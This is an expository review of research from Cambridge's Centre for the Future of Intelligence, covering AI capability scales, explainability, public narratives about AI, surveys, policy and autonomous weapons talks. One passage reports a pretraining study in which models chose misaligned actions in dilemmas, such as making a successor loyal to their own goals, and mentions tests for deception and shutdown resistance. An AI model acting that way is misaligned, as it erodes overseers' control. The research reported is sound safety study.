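CFI's DARPA-funded project RECOG-AI (Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence) set out to provide a framework and benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for measuring such differences. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) had the same aim and probably belonged to the project or grew out of it. Burden's team inferred the abilities of 68 competition agents, whose design they did not know, from each agent's results on 69 simple tasks. For instance, if an agent misses food only when the food is small and far away, the cause is more likely to be poor vision than poor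 navigation. The drawback was that experts had to work out by hand what each task required.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gave that job to a language model. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and Burden were among the authors, and *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The method has four steps:

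1. The researchers wrote 18 scales for how much a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale.
3. Fifteen language models answered the questions.
4. For each model and scale, the researchers plotted the success rate against the level of demand. They used only questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a curve.

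The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand, k is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. Ability is meant to describe the model alone, whereas a test score also depends on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, got 62% of the relevant natural science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. If a tester added many copies of the hardest questions, its score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

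The scales also exposed problems with the benchmarks. One set of civil service exam questions, intended to measure logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. This may explain some of the disagreement about whether AI can reason. Microsoft, whose researchers co-led the work, reports in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the same model can score above 90% on an easier "reasoning" test and below 15% on a harder one.

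Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this predictor with a language model they had trained to predict success from the text, and with a simpler method that used numerical representations of the words. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

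| Questions | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings helped most on unfamiliar material, where predictions are most useful. But for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure may actually be the AUROC for familiar tasks, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models in the 2025 version of the study.

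The scales cover only text, and the set has few very hard questions. OpenAI's o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so the set would need harder ones to show the limits of the much stronger models of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues proposed a second set of scales for levels 5 to 10. The evidence on understanding other minds was also limited because it came from only about 300 questions.

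Another possible weakness is that one AI system did the rating. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed by five people. Zhou and colleagues accept that there is no true level against which to check either set of ratings. The best reason to trust the scales is that they predict results. Others have begun to use them. *Scales++ (2025)* used 16 of the dimensions to choose smaller test sets that cost less to run.

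### Whose idea of intelligence?

Science, Value and the Future of Intelligence examined judgements such as which abilities belong on such a list. Alexandrova and John led the project, according to CFI's *Science of Intelligence and its Values*, which also lists the philosopher Rune Nyrup as an associate fellow. The project started from the premise that values can help science by directing research towards justice and wellbeing, but can also harm it when they are hidden in theories and methods and take on the authority of science. It aimed to determine what the science of intelligence should study, how it should do so, and how researchers should present it to the public.

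Trrrrr won the full Animal-AI competition, but ironbar did slightly better on the 40 tasks that the children played. Which agent counts as more intelligent therefore depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each one gets. The choice of tasks also affects what developers build. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they examined required no social understanding or spatial reasoning. Developers who compete on those benchmarks have little reason to improve either ability.

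People have long used claims about intelligence to justify ranking and ruling others, including in defence of colonialism, eugenics and the exclusion of women. Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) argues that this history still affects how people think about AI. For example, those who associate intelligence with the right to rule will readily imagine that a more intelligent machine would dominate them.

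One reply is that a measure can be useful whatever its origin. Alfred Binet developed his early intelligence test in France to find children who needed extra help at school, and the later misuse of such tests did not make them useless for that purpose. Zhou and colleagues' scales draw partly on a century of human testing but can still predict where a language model will fail.

The reply works for claims about prediction, which anyone can check. It leaves open which predictions are worth making and whether a high score entitles anyone to anything. Cave's argument is strongest when people turn a profile of abilities into a ranking of worth. A profile is harder to turn into such a ranking than a single number is, but anyone can still do it by adding up the scores.

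### Transparency and trustworthiness

Even a good measure of a system's ability does not settle what people should know about it when it makes decisions about them. Trust and Transparency dealt with two properties that are easy to confuse. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) defined trustworthiness as how far people can reasonably trust a model's outputs, and transparency as attempts to give people relevant information about how the model works.

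A system can be transparent or trustworthy without being both. A bank could publish the code and training data of a lending model that makes bad decisions. A medical device could have an excellent record although nobody outside its manufacturer knows how it works. Transparency helps when it lets people find out whether a system deserves their trust, so publishing code does little for people who can't read it.

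Explanations of individual decisions are supposed to close that gap. Bhatt and Adrian Weller, both at CFI, worked with colleagues at the Partnership on AI and elsewhere to find out how organisations used them. The team interviewed about 50 people in two groups:

- About 20 data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools described the problems they hoped such tools would solve.
- About 30 people from some 20 companies, universities and non-profit organisations described how their organisations used explanations, and for whom.

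The most common technique estimated how much each piece of information had contributed to a decision, usually with Shapley values. For example, a lending model might score an applicant 50 with no information about her, 60 with only her income, 70 with only her repayment history and 90 with both. Income adds 10 points if it is included first and 20 if it is included after repayment history, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. The value for repayment history is 25, and the two values add up to the full 40-point rise.

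Bhatt and colleagues found that these explanations mostly served the engineers who built the models. Engineers used them to find errors and check a model before release. Of the eight uses the study lists in detail, five were for engineers, three were for specialists such as loan officers and content moderators, and none was for the people whose loans or posts were at stake. One researcher said that senior managers had pushed for explainability, but in some organisations it became a box to tick.

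Organisations had practical reasons to keep explanations internal. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in its data. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and others risked revealing private information. It is also hard to tell an applicant what she could change to get a different result, because the nearest successful case in the data may not be one she could realistically match. Many organisations had not decided what they wanted an explanation to achieve.

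Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, so the sample probably leaned towards those already interested in responsible AI. That makes the lack of explanations for the public more striking. But the interviews took place before companies began offering large language models to the public, so they can't show what organisations do now.

CFI's more recent work on prediction offers another basis for trust. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their forecasts of a model's success could help people choose the right model for a task, or withhold a task when failure would have serious consequences. These forecasts require no access to a model's inner workings, but they would not tell an applicant why a bank turned her down. European data protection law entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which a forecast of the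 model's success rate does not provide.

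## Public stories, policy, weapons and democracy

Most people form their opinions about AI partly from films, news reports and advertisements, which CFI and the Royal Society studied together in the AI Narratives project. CFI held that how people talk about a new technology can significantly affect its development, its regulation and what the public thinks of it.

### Why stories about AI might matter

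More than 150 people took part in the project's four workshops, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. They discussed several effects that stories about AI could have. Exaggerated hopes might attract research money and then damage public confidence when the technology disappointed. Exaggerated fears might lead to rules that block useful systems. Who appears in the stories, and who doesn't, might influence who chooses to work on AI.

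The organisers looked for precedents in nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. In 1954 the head of the US atomic energy agency promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting him decades later. Several participants thought fear had made the nuclear industry take safety more seriously. The dispute over modified crops came to be about corporate power and the legacy of colonialism as well as food. These accounts came from people who had lived through the debates, so they are useful as testimony but can't be used to separate the effect of a story from the effect of the events behind it. For example, the public may have distrusted the companies selling modified crops because of what the companies did, not because of the stories told about them.

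The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* set out the results. English-language stories usually gave AI a human body and tended towards either utopia or disaster. Films need actors, a perfect world makes a dull plot, and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. The imprint is dated November 2018, but the society announced publication on 11 December, in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* gives 11 December 2019, but the year must be a mistake, because the article describes *Blade Runner 2049*, released in October 2017, as having come out "last autumn".

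The workshops also dealt with race and gender. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features, which fits an old racist association between whiteness and intellect. In the film *Ex Machina*, the man who judges whether a female robot has human-like intelligence was chosen because he would find her attractive. CFI continued this work in its programme AI: Narratives and Justice.

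The first phase had covered only the English-speaking West. The British press often illustrates AI with the Terminator, whereas the best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat. CFI's Global AI Narratives project compared such traditions from 2018 to 2022, with funding from DeepMind's ethics unit, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust. It culminated in Cave and Dihal's book *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of visions of intelligent machines from cultures whose stories are often overshadowed by Hollywood's.

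### What the British public had heard

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Of these, 85% had heard of AI. When asked how they would describe it to a friend, 622 answered. Of those, 42% gave a plausible description, writing about computers doing something like thinking or learning, while 25% mentioned robots.

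The survey then presented eight scenarios, made up of four hopes and a matching fear for each. The table gives percentages. "Concerned", "excited" and "likely" count only people who chose one of the three most extreme points on a ten-point scale.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers make daily life easier | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 |
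| Machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 |
| Medicine lets us live forever | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 |
| Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 |
| People prefer AI's company to other people's | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 |
| Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 |

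Only two scenarios, easier lives and longer lives, excited more people than they worried. The replacement scenario mistakenly combined work with friendship, so its 51% figure does not measure anxiety about jobs alone.

These figures measure how common certain ideas were, not where people got them. Someone may fear for her job because of a film or because her employer has just bought new software. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, which Cave and colleagues considered too few to support a conclusion. The differences between groups don't clearly identify the source either. Men were more likely than women to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (48% against 39%), as one would expect if the idea spreads through science fiction aimed at boys. But people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of it than better-off people (39% against 47%).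 Cave and colleagues found this surprising, given how often tabloids print pictures of the Terminator.

An experiment that varies the message is better evidence of influence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk had the least. The choice of story therefore seems to matter. It is harder to establish whether any story has changed a law or the direction of research, and the Royal Society's report called for more evidence on that.

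### When the audience is a machine

Sarah Dillon, the project's co-leader, had also asked, "Who is telling AI its narratives?" She thought more diverse fiction could improve the language and data used to build AI systems. This was a minor part of the argument in 2018, but it now has the best experimental support of any part.

Language models first learn by predicting vast amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI seen during pretraining affects how a model later behaves. The team came from Geodesic Research, the universities of Cambridge and Oxford, and the UK AI Security Institute, and included an independent researcher. The paper does not list CFI among their affiliations.

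They trained four versions of a fairly small model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI. Two versions received extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either well or badly. These included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots. They then gave each version thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

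| Text about AI in training | Dilemmas that the extra documents covered | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had much more effect than bad ones, and the effect lasted through further training. After all four models had received the same training as assistants, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after that training, so stories about evil machines don't necessarily make a model behave worse.

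The experiment provides little evidence about fiction in particular, because the filter that removed text about AI caught about 9% of all documents, including safety research and journalism as well as novels. A choice between two written options is also a limited guide to what a capable system would do when it can act on its own.

Developers have nevertheless begun to use the idea. Anthropic trained its Claude models on documents about their principles and on fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably. IFLScience quotes Anthropic's researchers as finding that the mixture significantly reduced misaligned behaviour on tests kept out of the training. They liked stories because a narrator can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. The characters may not need to be AIs, since the experiments in *Story Imprinting* (2026) changed an assistant's behaviour with stories about humans.

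### From principles to choices

Policy and Responsible Innovation dealt with the people who make decisions about AI. CFI took its definition of responsible innovation from Jack Stilgoe and colleagues, who in 2013 described it as a shared effort to look after the future by steering science and technology now. On this view, a company can't leave a product's social effects for regulators to handle after launch. Other industries had tried this approach with mixed results, and CFI wanted to know what AI developers could learn from them. It also asked how company leaders could balance short-term commercial pressure with wider, longer-term problems.

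By 2019 companies and governments had published many lists of ethical principles for AI. Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen Cave, in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), argued that these were only a start. Nearly everyone can agree to fairness, privacy and autonomy because the words are so general. Disagreement begins when one value has to give way to another, so they proposed that researchers study those conflicts directly:

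- using personal data to improve services, against respecting privacy and autonomy
- making more accurate predictions, against treating people fairly and equally
- personalising what people see, against keeping a sense of solidarity between citizens
- automating tasks for convenience, against people's chance to develop and use their own abilities

The companies that kept explanations of their models internal, partly for fear of revealing private data, faced this kind of conflict between transparency and privacy. A principle in favour of both would not have helped them choose. Naming the conflict doesn't resolve it, because someone still has to decide whose interests count for more, but it lets the people affected see the decision and object to it.

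In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the interest in stories to policy. They argued that describing AI development as a race between nations or companies is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Officials who believe a rival is about to win will see less room for caution or cooperation, and their response can start a real race. That gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict between states more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers and governments to present AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

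Their argument about how a race might begin is persuasive, but it is weaker once states have real military or commercial reasons to compete. A government that expects an advantage from AI weapons will not give it up just because people use a different metaphor.

### Joining the near term and the long term

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also objected to the division between researchers who worked on present harms, such as biased decisions, and those who worked on much more powerful future systems. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), they argued that the two groups needed each other. Methods for understanding today's systems may help with later ones, and the rules and institutions that governments set up now will shape what they can do when AI is more powerful.

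A common objection is that attention is limited, and frightening predictions about the future take it away from people AI is already harming. Cave had endorsed a version of this worry in the 2018 report with the Royal Society, which warned that implausible humanoid robots could overshadow bias, privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure. The report also said that many subjects of popular stories were decades or centuries away.

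That estimate now looks wrong. Developers now test their models for deception and resistance to shutdown, which counted as long-term concerns in 2018. This supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, since a field that had ignored such problems until they appeared would have had little to offer. The objection is still partly useful as advice to campaigners. If people respond more readily to warnings about jobs and children than to warnings about extinction, campaigners need not give the two kinds of risk equal space in a leaflet, even if researchers treat them as equally urgent.

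CFI built the connection into its later programme AI: Futures and Responsibility, which aims to make AI's long-term development "demonstrably safe and maximally beneficial to humanity". Ó hÉigeartaigh was still its director in September 2025. Whittlestone had left CFI in 2021. Besides foresight, governance and safety, CFI listed a strand on the global politics of AI, co-chaired by Kerry McInerney and Haydn Belfield. This strand was also part of AI: Narratives and Justice, so the people studying competition between states shared a project with those studying stories.

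### How much did governments listen?

The University of Cambridge claims in *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* that CFI's research and lobbying led governments and companies around the world to introduce measures on AI, and put AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body.

The second claim has good support from Cora Govett, a senior official in the responsible department. She said that Cave gave her team "critical help" in establishing the need for the new body and "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. Her statement is evidence that Cave personally had real influence at an important moment, but it does not show that the government would have left AI out without him.

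Other evidence shows mainly that policymakers knew CFI and thought well of it. CFI submitted evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in December 2017. The AI Narratives team's slides in ITU's *Global AI Narratives* quote the committee calling CFI and similar institutes "excellent, existing, examples" of collaboration between disciplines. At a UN summit, CFI members led one of four tracks, on trust in AI. The university concludes from this that CFI's research set the agenda for all the UN bodies in the debate, which goes too far. The university also mentions that CFI contributed to American and European strategies, but this does not show which of their provisions would have been different without CFI.

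### Weapons that choose their targets

CFI's autonomous weapons project began with the legal question of whether, and how far, anyone should entrust decisions with serious and irreversible consequences to non-human actors. Courts and governments have long dealt with delegated authority, but they have delegated it to people or to institutions made up of people.

Responsibility is part of the difficulty with autonomous weapons, because a court can't punish a drone. But even if a state accepted liability for every strike its weapons made, whether a machine should decide to kill would remain an open question. Compensation is a much better remedy for a wrongly refused loan than for a death.

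When the project started, diplomats were just moving from informal to formal talks. In 2017 a group of government experts took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty now has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026.

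The review conference in Geneva that November was the obvious chance. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations should start. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text then grew weaker:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon, the draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
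3. Overnight, this became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of this account rely on delegates' reports from a closed meeting. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, confirms that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. The two sources differ somewhat on blame. Løvold's headline names both Russia and the United States, but he writes that Russia refused the word "negotiate" at the end, while the Americans had helped to weaken earlier drafts.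 The Associated Press reported that campaigners blamed both countries and complained most about Russia.

After nine years of formal talks, governments have not agreed on an answer to CFI's question, or even agreed to negotiate one. The wording they did agree on leaves a binding protocol possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could take a more pessimistic view. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already been used in a few conflicts.

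Løvold concluded that states that want a ban will have to pursue it elsewhere. States did this with the 1997 treaty on landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and an agreement on autonomous weapons without them would leave out the states with the most advanced systems.

### Who answers for a machine's decisions?

Politics and Democracy asked what kind of politics could control AI, and what kind might result from it. CFI worried that elections come too often, and public opinion is too restrictive, for democracies to manage a change lasting decades. One alternative is to leave regulation to experts, and CFI asked how much that would reduce public confidence.

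The *Scary Robots* survey suggests that handing decisions about AI to experts could do serious harm. About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did, and others thought companies and politicians never listened. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Leaving the decisions to experts would give such people another reason to feel ignored.

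It is also unclear whether public opinion holds governments back. In a more recent King's College London survey, covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. In a poll by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos, 39% of UK adults saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as more of an opportunity. The institute treats this as an obstacle to the government's plans for faster adoption, but it could equally be a reason to change those plans.

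The project's other questions were about political representation. A politician acts on behalf of voters, who can demand reasons and remove her. CFI asked whether a machine could be a representative or have interests of its own to be represented, and who would be accountable if software did more and more of the work of government.

David Runciman, the political theorist who probably led the project, later approached these questions through older artificial agents in *The Handover: How We Gave Control of our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*. In How To Academy's (2023) summary, he argues that states and corporations are already "supremely powerful artificial entities that may yet destroy us". A state can go to war when most of its citizens would rather not, and a company can pursue profit in ways that trouble many of its staff. Both can outlive their founders. On this view, people have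 centuries of experience living with powerful things they made and only partly control.

Comparing AI with states and corporations is more useful for understanding power than for assigning responsibility. Voters can dismiss a minister and a court can jail a company director, because states and corporations act through people. When software decides who receives a benefit, there may be nobody to hold responsible unless the law names an official who must answer for it.
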